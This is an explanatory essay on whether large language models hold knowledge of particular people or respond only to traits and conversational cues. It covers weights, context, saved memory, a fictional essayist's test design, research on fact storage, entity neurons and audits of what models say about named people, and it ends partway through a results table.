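# Do Large Language Models Know Particular People, or Only Respond to Traits and Conversational Cues?

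## What it would mean for a language model to know a person

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models on huge collections of writing, much of it from the public internet, and offer them as chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some of the people who wrote that text, or are described in it, later use the assistants. This raises a question that hardly came up with older software: does the program have information about this particular user, or does it only respond to the kind of person the user seems to be from the conversation?

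Suppose a woman opens a new chat every few weeks to get comments on something she has written. The assistant is blunt with her each time and skips the basics, while her friends say it gently encourages them. She concludes that it knows her, and she may be right. But two sentences of her prose may be enough to mark her as a professional, and the assistant would be as blunt with any professional. Or the company may keep notes from her earlier chats and give them to the model at the start of each new one. Her experience fits all three explanations. The difference matters to her in at least one practical way, because she can delete a note in her settings but has to petition the company about anything the model learned about her in training.

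### Weights, context and activations

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers it multiplies and adds with whenever it processes text. If Anyone Builds It's *A Full Description of an LLM* describes Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights that anyone can download. The weights started out random, and training on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) gave them their final values. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* describe training as "blame assignment, repeated". At each step, the model predicts the next token of some real text, a calculation called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight then changes slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

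Training can store information about a person in a model's weights without creating a readable entry under her name. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, models keep no copies of their training data, and training only adjusts their weights. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that a model may learn to recognise public figures, and that replies sometimes contain personal information about people who appear many times online.

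The context is all the text the model receives for one reply: the company's instructions, any saved notes or files, and the conversation so far. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. An assistant can refer to a remark from ten minutes ago because the software resends the earlier turns to the model with each new message.

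As the model processes the context, it computes temporary values called activations. Llama 3.1 405B turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers, so a 1,000-token text produces about 16.4 million activations at the first of its 126 layers. Each later layer computes new activations from the earlier ones. The activations change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed.

An ordinary chat doesn't change the weights because the program only predicts text, without computing errors or adjusting anything in response to them. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a reply as depending on the query and on a memory state M, which pairs the weights θ with any activations m the model has computed from earlier text. In the middle of a chat, M = (θ₀, m), where θ₀ is the weights as training left them. When the user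 opens a new chat with no saved notes, M = (θ₀, ∅), meaning the same weights and no history. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

There are exceptions. OpenAI lists information from users among its training sources, with an opt-out, so a chat today can shape a later model. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does this much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning billions of tokens of user interactions into a training signal and releasing new weights as often as every five hours. Developers can also train a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter, for each user, although *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) notes that most personalisation today keeps a user's facts outside the weights.

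Adapters aside, all users of a given model get the same weights, including the users whose chats helped train it. What the weights hold about a person therefore can't affect her chat differently from anyone else's until something in the context points to her. Asking whether a model "knows" its user means asking both what the weights contain about her and what in the conversation would bring it out.

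The training cutoff limits which people a model can know from its weights. It is the date after which a model has seen no new training text, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives it as June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. A novelist whose first book and first public mention came in September 2026 cannot be in that model's weights, so if the assistant discusses her book, the information came from the context. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The two dates can be months apart. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training text. Someone who became known in those five months may be only weakly represented in the weights.

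### Three explanations for familiar treatment

One explanation is stored individual knowledge, which is information in the weights about one particular person beyond what is true of similar people. This would include the fact that a certain historian quarrelled with her publisher over an index, but not that she probably owns a lot of books, which the model could infer about any historian.

Another is a trait response, which depends on the kind of person the user seems to be and would be the same for anyone who seemed to be that kind of person. The user may state the traits outright, but more often the model infers them from cues. These can be almost anything in the context, such as a first name, a dialect, a choice of topic or the ending of an email address. A trait response can be very specific without involving any knowledge of the individual. For example, a reply tailored to a retired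 Scottish anaesthetist who keeps bees would feel uncanny to the user who received it, but the model would respond the same way to anyone else who seemed to fit that description.

Finally, the context may contain a record of the person. With saved memory, software keeps notes about a user outside the model and adds them to the context of later chats. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* distinguishes ChatGPT's saved memories, which stay until the user deletes them, from the "Reference chat history" setting, under which relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". With either one, the model's weights are the same as for any other user, and the information about this user comes from the context. Uploaded files can also provide such a record, as can web search, where the assistant looks up the user's name and replies as though it had already known what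 it found. Users often don't know what the context contains. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, points out that the programming tool Claude Code places the e-mail address of a logged-in user's account in the context, and that folder names and memory files can also contain the user's name.

Comparing a reply with the context can show that a detail didn't come from a saved note, but not whether the assistant knows the person or only her type. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies output as contextual knowledge if the input text entails it, and otherwise as parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge from the weights. By this rule, if the assistant names the historian's second book and the title appears nowhere in the conversation, the notes or the search results, the title came from the weights. But stereotypes come from the weights too. If the assistant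 assumes without being told that a historian will want footnotes, the context doesn't entail that either, so the rule also classifies the assumption as parametric knowledge.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes how models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. A model may therefore attribute some of a celebrity's traits to a user with the same name, even when the saved notes describe that user as a plumber from Leeds.

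### Why consistent treatment settles so little

The woman with the blunt assistant has one kind of evidence, that the bluntness recurs. But in each new chat she uses the same vocabulary as last month, has much the same interests, makes requests in the same manner, and probably signs off with the same name. The model's weights have not changed either, so similar input should give similar output, with some variation because the software picks each word partly at random. We should expect about the same consistency whether the model has stored knowledge of her, is responding to her traits, or is using a saved note. The recurring bluntness therefore cannot favour one of these explanations, however many times she observes it.

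The assistant may also be like that with everybody. Her friends' reports of gentle encouragement are some evidence against this, though friends ask for different things in different words. Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems* separates personalisation, which adapts a system to the individual user, from personality, which is the humour, scepticism or friendliness that a company gives the product. Before anyone explains why a model treats a person specially, somebody has to check that it does, by sending the same request under other people's names.

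What would help is variation. She would have to return as somebody else, or somebody else would have to return as her.

### From a name to facts to a type

In many cases, stored knowledge and trait responses are two stages of one process, though they look like competing explanations. Suppose a user gives a name that appears widely in the training text, and the model recalls that this person has written four books on inland waterways and reviews for a newspaper. From those facts, the model classes her as an experienced professional writer. Its reply is blunt because it gives blunt replies to such writers in general.

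It is unclear whether the model knows her in that case. Its weights held information about her, and the reply depended on that information. But any writer of the same standing would get the same treatment, and a complete unknown could get it by mentioning four books. When a famous name changes a reply, this shows that the model has information associated with the name, but it leaves open whether the model used that information for anything more than sorting the person into a category.

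The chain can also start with something other than a name. If a model could identify an author from her prose alone, her style would replace the name and the later steps would be the same. A type of person can also suggest a name. For example, an e-mail address at a very small company, together with a job title, may leave only one well-known candidate.

A sharper test is to compare a well-known person with an unknown one who shares every trait that might matter, and see whether the model still treats them differently. Zhong and colleagues do this with what they call affiliation twins. For each real, well-known figure in artificial intelligence, they invent a user with the same employer and an ordinary name. Comparing the figure with the twin varies whether the name is recognisable while holding the employer constant. They also compare the twin with an invented member of the public, who has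 the same kind of name but a different employer.

The idea can be put as a subtraction. Let B(n, t, s) be the average bluntness of the replies to a user with name n, stated traits t and writing style s. The individual remainder for a person is then

B(her name, t, s) − B(twin's name, t, s)

with t and s the same in both terms. A remainder near zero means that her traits account for her treatment, at least for that behaviour and that request. It takes several twins to estimate this properly, because an invented name has associations of its own with age, sex, class and country. If two twins differ from each other as much as she differs from them, there is nothing to explain.

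### A worked example

Hester Quillane is a fictional essayist of about sixty who has written four books on canals in a recognisable style, with long, dry sentences that put the joke in a subordinate clause. To find out why her AI assistant is blunt with her, she writes a short draft complaining about her village's new bus timetable. She has never published on that subject, so the topic doesn't identify her. An editor then writes a second version with the same facts and argument in plain, unremarkable prose.

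She holds four conversations from her usual account, each in a new chat with the same request for comments. In two she submits the draft under her own name, once in each version, and in the other two she uses an invented name. For the fifth conversation, a stranger uses his own account to submit the plain version under his own unknown name. He adds a sentence of description that fits Quillane, saying that the writer is about sixty, an essayist, and the author of four books of non-fiction. The sentence must not ask for frankness, or the reply would show only that the model follows instructions. Web search is off throughout, because a search for her name would produce much the same pattern as knowledge in the weights.

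In the table each column supposes that one mechanism alone produces the bluntness, and that users who trigger nothing get gentle comments.

| Conversation | Saved record on her account | Trait response to cues in the text | Chain from name to facts to type | Knowledge of her beyond her type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own name, own style | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |
| Own name, plain style | Blunt | Gentle | Blunt | Blunt |
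| Invented name, own style | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt only if the style identifies her | Blunt only if the style identifies her |
| Invented name, plain style | Blunt | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |
| Stranger with her traits described | Gentle | Blunt | Blunt | Gentle |

The top row is her everyday experience, and all its entries are the same. Her invented name with the plain draft tests for a saved record. If the assistant is still blunt when neither name nor prose points to her, it is getting the information from her account. Her own name with the plain draft tests for a trait response. Without her style, the assistant has only the name, and if it retrieves nothing from that, the name suggests little more than a woman, probably British. Only the stranger's case distinguishes the chain from knowledge of her beyond her type, because he is also treated bluntly if being an experienced essayist is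 all that counts.

Real results would be less tidy than the table. Bluntness comes in degrees and varies from run to run, so each conversation in the table represents many runs. Several mechanisms can also work at once. Quillane's style is an ambiguous cue, since it might identify her and certainly shows that the writer is practised. Drafts by an equally accomplished essayist who has never published would help separate these effects, because they show the same skill without identifying a known writer. A mismatch between name and prose could also change the reply for reasons unrelated to Quillane's standing as a writer. Her name above flat prose might suggest an impostor, and her prose under an unknown name might suggest an imitator.

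The stranger's conversation also has a flaw. It states his traits, whereas in the plain-style conversation under her own name the model has to infer hers from the name, and a model may respond more strongly to stated traits than to inferred ones. A cleaner comparison puts the descriptive sentence in both conversations and changes only the name, which is the subtraction described earlier.

Even then, whoever writes the description can match only the traits that come to mind. The bluntness may be due to Quillane's fame for savage book reviews, which "about sixty, an essayist, four books" leaves out. The writer can add the reviews, but with the canals and the village added too, the description ends up fitting only one person, and the stranger becomes Quillane under another name rather than someone else of her type. How much to match is therefore a judgement about which traits make a type, and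 two careful experimenters could judge differently and report different remainders.

A remainder of zero would also not prove that the weights hold nothing about Quillane. The model may not draw on that information when commenting on a complaint about buses, but would when answering a question about canal locks. If there is a remainder, the training cutoff offers another check. A model whose training text ended before Quillane published anything cannot hold knowledge of her, so her name should have no effect on its responses, but her prose should still mark her as a practised writer. Older models differ from newer ones in many other ways, so the twins would have to be run through the older model too.

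## How facts about a named person are stored and retrieved

Hester Quillane's experiment depended partly on whether her name alone could retrieve anything stored in the model's weights. This is hard to study with a real essayist because nobody outside the company knows how often she appears in the training text, or in what words. A model that correctly gives her birthplace may have learned it from a profile of her, or from a quiz page with the same question and its answer. Some researchers have therefore trained small models on text about invented people, so that they know everything the model has read about each person.

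### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. A program drew these details at random and independently, except that the city of work was always where the employer had its headquarters. The program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about fifty templates. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, who grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

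The random draws make guessing nearly useless. Among real people, a childhood in Princeton makes some universities more likely than others, so a model could guess fairly well from the type of person alone. Anya's birthplace carries no information about her university, so a model that reliably names the universities of people like her must have stored them.

In pretraining, a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) learned to predict the text of all 100,000 biographies. In fine-tuning, it trained further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The test then used the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had trained on these people's biographies, but not on any questions about them.

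The model memorised the biographies almost perfectly. When given a biography up to the start of an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered almost none of the questions about the second half of the people. A larger model with about 7,000 weights per person, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, had the same problem.

The problem was that each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order. The model could predict Anya's employer from all the preceding text without connecting it to her name, since her birth date, birthplace and university together identify her just as well. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Just before the employer's name, a probe could identify the employer 99.5% of the time, compared with about 2% at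 earlier points in the biography. The information was in the weights, but retrieving it required most of the biography, and a question supplies only the name. Birth dates fit this explanation, since they always came straight after the name and the model got 33% of them right.

With five versions of each biography, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Rewording without shuffling raised it only to 41%. When the biographies were both reworded and shuffled, probes could read nearly all the attributes before the biography had stated any of them, and could read them from the activations for the name alone. This is probably because the name is the only thing that reliably precedes the facts when they come in any order.

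This suggests that a model learns more about a real person from several different descriptions than from many copies of the same one. If 400 bookshop pages repeat a publisher's blurb word for word, a model trained on them might be able to complete the blurb but not name the book's author.

How well a model retrieves facts about a person also depends on other people's biographies. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, left the original people's single biographies unchanged, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then to have done the same for everyone else. Replacing the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia and books brought no such gain, so the added text had to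 resemble the original biographies. A model may therefore answer questions about an obscure novelist more accurately if its training data includes thousands of well-documented novelists with similar profiles.

The city of work was consistently the hardest attribute. Because it followed from the employer, the model tended to connect Menlo Park with Meta rather than with Anya. This is an early, very small case of the problem with types, since what the model had learned about Anya's city was true of everyone at Meta. Retrieval is also limited by the reversal curse, in which a model that can recall a fact from a name may be unable to recall the name from the fact.

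### How many people would fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later paper in the same series, measured how much of this a model can hold. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question between equally likely answers. An attribute with 200 equally likely values takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The invented people in this paper have two possible genders, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person's facts come to

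log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The birth date accounts for a third of that. The city of work adds nothing, because anyone who knows the employer can look it up.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of between 1 million and 500 million weights on up to 10 million such people. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, more or less regardless of their shape. (The technical literature usually calls weights "parameters", hence "bits per parameter".) If the ratio holds for larger models, one with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates to be more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Rounding a biography up to 50 bits gives

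7,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 50 = 280,000,000 people.

This is a generous upper limit, because it ignores the space needed to store the names and leaves no room for grammar, chemistry or anything else. Fifty bits is also very little information about a person. It covers the contents of a short form, but Quillane's feuds, her books and the way she builds a sentence would take far more.

The ratio depends on how it is measured. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per weight by training models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model must have memorised anything it could predict about them. That ratio would raise the ceiling to about 504 million people.

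Their definition of memorisation is more useful here than the number. Let x be a page about a historian, R a reference model that has learned how such pages generally go, and T the model under study. H(x | R) is the number of bits needed to write out the page with R's help, and H(x | R, T) is the number needed with help from both. What T has memorised about this page in particular is

H(x | R) − H(x | R, T).

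The reference model, R, already predicts archives and footnotes, so only what T adds counts, such as the quarrel over the index. This is close to an exact version of the idea that knowledge of an individual is what a model has beyond what is true of similar people. Applying it to a real historian would be difficult, because R would have to be trained on a great deal of text about historians and none about her. In their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used as R a larger model trained on much more data, including all of T's training data.

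Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise particular passages until their capacity is full. As the amount of text grows further, the memorised detail gives way to general patterns. Commercial models are well past that point. One model they mention has 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text.

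### Why real models hold far fewer

The figure of 2 bits per weight applies only when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that with 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight, and it fell by a further factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. The table applies these ratios to the same model with 7 billion weights, although the experiments used much smaller models.

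| Training conditions | Bits per weight | People at 50 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, biographies only | 2 | 280 million |
| 100 exposures, biographies only | 1 | 140 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 7 million |

Frequent repetition offsets most of this loss. With 1,000 exposures, the same proportion of junk reduced the amount stored by only a factor of 1.3 relative to the middle row. Marking the useful text by starting each biography with a special token, much as a web page carries its domain name, shrank the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned to prioritise that source without anyone labelling it as reliable. A model may therefore retain more from a paragraph about Quillane on a site dense with facts than from the same paragraph on a site full of advertising.

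*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found thresholds rather than the gradual decline the table suggests. The researchers mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied both the size of the model and the biographies' share of the text. A model with 410 million weights memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but got about 80% of the facts right at 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million weights still got almost none of the facts right after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

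Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. The model's capacity is limited, and training favours whatever most reduces the total prediction error. Storing a rarely mentioned fact reduces the error less than getting slightly better at ordinary English, so a small model uses its capacity for English. A larger model has already made most of the easy improvements in English, so the rare fact becomes worth storing. For the same reason, the model memorised more people in total when the researchers dropped some of the biographies at random, which made the rest come up more often.

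On this account, the amount a model stores about a moderately well-known person isn't proportional to her publicity. A small model may store almost nothing after training on hundreds of pages about her, while a larger model trained on the same pages stores most of what they contain. But the experiment gave every invented person the same amount of coverage, so the boundary between people a model has stored and people it hasn't is probably less sharp for real people.

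Recent models show the same dependence on size and exposure. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, including 345 that asked for a computer scientist's research field and one checkable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Among open models, whose size is public, each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 percentage points to the overall score, while newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably answer questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations. At 2 bits per weight, that model would have room for 64 billion short biographies, nearly eight for every person alive. Since there is enough space in principle, the model misses minor researchers because little text covers them and that text competes with everything else it learns.

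### From a name to one neuron

The training experiments show when facts become attached to a name, but not which parts of the model make the connection. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for these parts in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, each containing thousands of units called neurons. A neuron responds to a certain pattern in the current activations by adding a fixed set of numbers to them, scaled by how strongly the pattern is present. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience, that a brain might have a single cell that responds to one's grandmother. The counterpart in a language model would be an entity cell, a neuron that responds to one particular person, place or organisation.

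The researchers chose 200 popular entities and wrote short prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, so they first converted each reading into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

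S = (mean of z)² ÷ (standard deviation of z).

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A neuron with readings of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. One with readings of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores 12.5. The first neuron responds to Trump whatever the prompt is about, whereas the second may be responding to "role". The top-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate cell for that entity. The search covered all 28 layers, but for 99% of the entities this neuron was in the first six, which suggests that the model identifies whom a text is about early on.

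A neuron could respond reliably to a name without affecting the model's output, so Yona and colleagues tested the candidate neurons by changing their activations. In the suppression test, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. They scaled recall so that 1 is normal and used the model's performance with unfamiliar names as the baseline. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996.

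Trump is a good comparison because a neuron for American presidents in general would have affected both men. This is about as direct as evidence gets that a model holds something specific to an individual, though it comes from a single pair. Over the full set, 131 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, meaning that the model lost a substantial part of its recall for the matching entity without breaking down generally.

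A multiplier of 0 would switch the cell off. At −3, the cell adds the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, which may disrupt recall of Obama more than switching the cell off would. The injection test is therefore an important second check, because it adds a cell's normal signal where the name is missing.

For that test, the researchers replaced the name in questions such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" with X. They set the activations at X to the average over many entities, which works like a generic famous name, then pushed Obama's cell towards, or beyond, the value it has when his name is present. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, it recovered 63.3% of the answers with the right cell, compared with 1.8% with only the generic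 average and 1.8% with another entity's cell.

For many entities, a single neuron can stand in for the name. It works like a shelf mark in a library, leading later layers to facts stored elsewhere. It can't contain the facts, since the same neuron helps with questions about both a spouse and a birthplace. The 63.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried nine injection strengths and kept the best one for each entity.

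### Is the cell for the person or the word?

To test whether a neuron that responds to "Barack Obama" detects only that sequence of letters, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspellings and other variants of the name. Most of them led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. These forms break into different tokens, so a detector for one fixed string should have missed many of them. The result suggests that the model first maps the different forms to a common identity and then retrieves facts about it. If so, a model could still identify a user who mistyped her name when signing a message.

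In the published list of cells, Helen of Troy has the same top cell as the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same one as Madrid. The method reads activations at the last token of a name, and in both pairs the names end in the same word. In these cases the cell seems to respond more to the place or the word than to the particular entity. The tests also don't distinguish the actor Will Smith from other men called Will Smith, because the prompts contain only the name. An unknown Will Smith who signs his messages might activate the actor's cell too.

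The results for people are also weaker than the total suggests. Only 26 of the 48 entries classed as people passed the suppression test, compared with 105 of the 152 places, organisations, films and other things. The 26 include Thor, Krishna and the bare names Peter and Paul, while the cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed. The experiment covered only popular entities, so it does not show whether little-known people would have cells of their own.

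The evidence also varies by model. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron, so instruction tuning need not disturb this mechanism. The evidence was much weaker in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons each passed the suppression test, but only 5 of the 40 passed the injection test. In OLMo-7B, 23 of 37 passed the injection test, but suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the comparison entity. These models can still recall facts about famous people, so they may spread each identity over many neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss.

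### Familiar names and missing facts

Models also have a more general signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each component, they measured how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones. They then picked the component with the largest difference in its weakest category, so that it had to work for all four.

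The resulting "known entity" component was active for LeBron James and for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". A matching "unknown entity" component was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, and for "Turquoise Submarine". To test whether these components influence answers, the researchers used steering, which means deliberately changing a model's activations. Strengthening the unknown signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question in a set about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known signal made it invent details about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set.

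The signals affect retrieval as well as willingness to answer. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. They attend less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the unknown signal makes them attend less to familiar ones too. A model may therefore have facts about a person in its weights but fail to retrieve them because her name didn't register as known. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" set off Gemma's unknown signal, whereas most misspellings of Obama still led to his cell in Qwen. These results come from different models and different measurements, but they are a reason not to assume that every model will recognize a misspelled name.

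Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads it to say it has insufficient information is on unless something inhibits it. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which inhibit this circuit, and the model answers. For "Michael Batkin", an unknown person, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

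The same thing can happen without any intervention. Anthropic found that a familiar name can switch off the model's refusal even when the model has no other information about the person, and it then makes up a plausible answer. This seems particularly likely for people who are moderately well known. If Quillane's name has appeared in enough contents pages and prize lists, an assistant might confidently credit her with a book about lighthouses that she never wrote. Recognizing her name would trigger the answer, but the model would be guessing from what essayists like her tend to write rather than drawing on knowledge of her.

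Gemma's known-entity signal is the same for an athlete and a song, so it can't carry information about who someone is. If an assistant were more formal with every user whose name triggered such a signal, it would be responding to fame as a trait.

In all of these experiments, the person is the subject of a question, and the researchers measured recall or refusal. None of them tested how the model treats a user who signs with that person's name.

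## What models can say when asked about named people

When asked about a person by name, a model can answer correctly without having any information about her. Suppose someone asks which languages Gesine Althoff (an invented name) speaks, and the model answers German. It may have inferred this from the name alone, having learned from many Gesines and many Althoffs which languages such people tend to speak. The answer would be right for nearly every woman with that name, so a real Gesine Althoff could confirm it and still not know whether the model had any information about her.

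### Measuring what is specific to one person

Twins help here as they did with bluntness. An experimenter asks the model the same question about the real person and about several matched invented names. The person-specific information in a fact is then

log₂ [p(fact | this name) ÷ p(fact | matched invented names)],

where p is the probability that the model gives the fact, averaged over the invented names in the second case. The result is in bits. At zero, the model gives the fact just as readily for people who don't exist. Each further bit means that it is twice as likely to give the fact for the real person as it was before. The measure resembles Morris and colleagues' definition of memorisation, with the invented names in place of their reference model.

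In a hypothetical example, a model gives "speaks German" with probability 0.90 for a real person and 0.88 for her twins, so the person-specific information is log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.88), or about 0.03 bits. It gives her correct birthplace, a small town, with probability 0.30 for her and 0.003 for the twins, which is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. An audit that counted only correct answers would score the model at 90% on her language and 30% on her birthplace, even though nearly all the person-specific information is about her birthplace.

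The choice of questions limits what an audit can find, because facts that are easy to guess can provide little evidence that a model knows a particular person. If the model already assigns "speaks German" a probability of 0.88 for the twins, complete certainty about the real person would add only log₂(1 ÷ 0.88), or 0.18 bits. A full date of birth, with about 35,000 plausible values, could add up to about 15 bits.

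The measure has some practical problems. A probability of 0.003 means about three hits in a thousand answers, so estimating it by repeated asking is slow, and many commercial services don't reveal the model's probabilities. If the model refuses to discuss a real person but guesses freely about her twins, the result is negative even when the weights contain her biography. The bits are also measured for a name, so if two real people share it, a high score may reflect the other person.

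### Ranking true facts against false ones

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test along these lines for models whose probabilities are available. It uses short sentences about people, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", covering 243 properties from the public database Wikidata. For a person h and a possible value v, the test computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the sentence, which is higher the less probable the model makes it. The score is

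s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)].

Here h₀ is the phrase "this person" and each h̃ is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much the real name raises the probability of the sentence, and the second measures how much a scrambled name does. Staufer sets α to 1, so the "this person" terms cancel, leaving a logarithmic comparison between the real name and its scrambled versions, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking of values. A fact counts as memorised if the true value outranks 100 false ones.

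The scrambled names are a weaker control than invented ones. "Enaj" no longer looks like a woman's name, so the correction removes only some of what a model could infer about a person from the name "Jane".

Staufer tested model recall of the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The results depended heavily on how many phrasings of a sentence had to succeed. When the true value had to come first in all eleven phrasings, Llama 3.1 8B counted as having memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of those about the others. When one successful phrasing was enough, the figure for the well-known group rose above 80%.

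Model size had a mixed effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.7% on lesser-known people, slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. But when larger models ranked the truth first, they tended to do so by a wider margin. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. All of these people had Wikidata entries, which most people don't.

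### What GPT-4o said about ordinary people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the test to commercial models and then to the general public. They compared eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 50 personal features. Commercial services rarely score user-supplied sentences, so the prompts ended with the first two letters of the true answer and the model had to complete the word. For example, "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" should produce "Hogwarts". Other prompts ended in random pairs of letters, to test whether the model kept returning to the same value.

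The researchers first compared 100 famous people with 100 non-existent names, which they made by recombining common first names and surnames. Most models gave the same answer far more consistently for the famous people. Grok-3's chosen answers about them were right 85% of the time for spouses and 71% for mothers, while the small model Ministral 8B was right 2% of the time for mothers. These facts are hard to guess from a celebrity's name alone, although the two-letter hint would have helped.

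Staufer and Morehouse also point to GPT-5's 85% score on birth dates, which they say no model could guess. That result is less secure, because the same scoring gave GPT-5 95% on dates of baptism and Grok-3 91% on phone numbers. It accepted any answer whose text was similar enough to the correct one, so it probably counted some wrong dates and numbers as correct.

For the second comparison, 303 European Union residents each entered their full name, chose three features and judged GPT-4o's answers. The model's top answer was right 45% of the time, and accuracy was at least 60% for 11 of the 50 features. The last column of the table gives a possible way to guess each of those 11 without any information about the individual.

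| Feature | Correct | People who chose it | What makes it guessable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 105 | First name |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 8 | Almost always zero |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 | Most people are heterosexual |
| Native language | 77% | 56 | Origin of the name |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 | Few options, partly regional |
| Hair colour | 72% | 43 | Few options, partly regional |
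| Facial hair | 71% | 14 | Few options, and sex |
| Awards received | 67% | 3 | Nothing obvious |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 30 | Origin of the name, and all participants spoke English |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 28 | Origin of the name |
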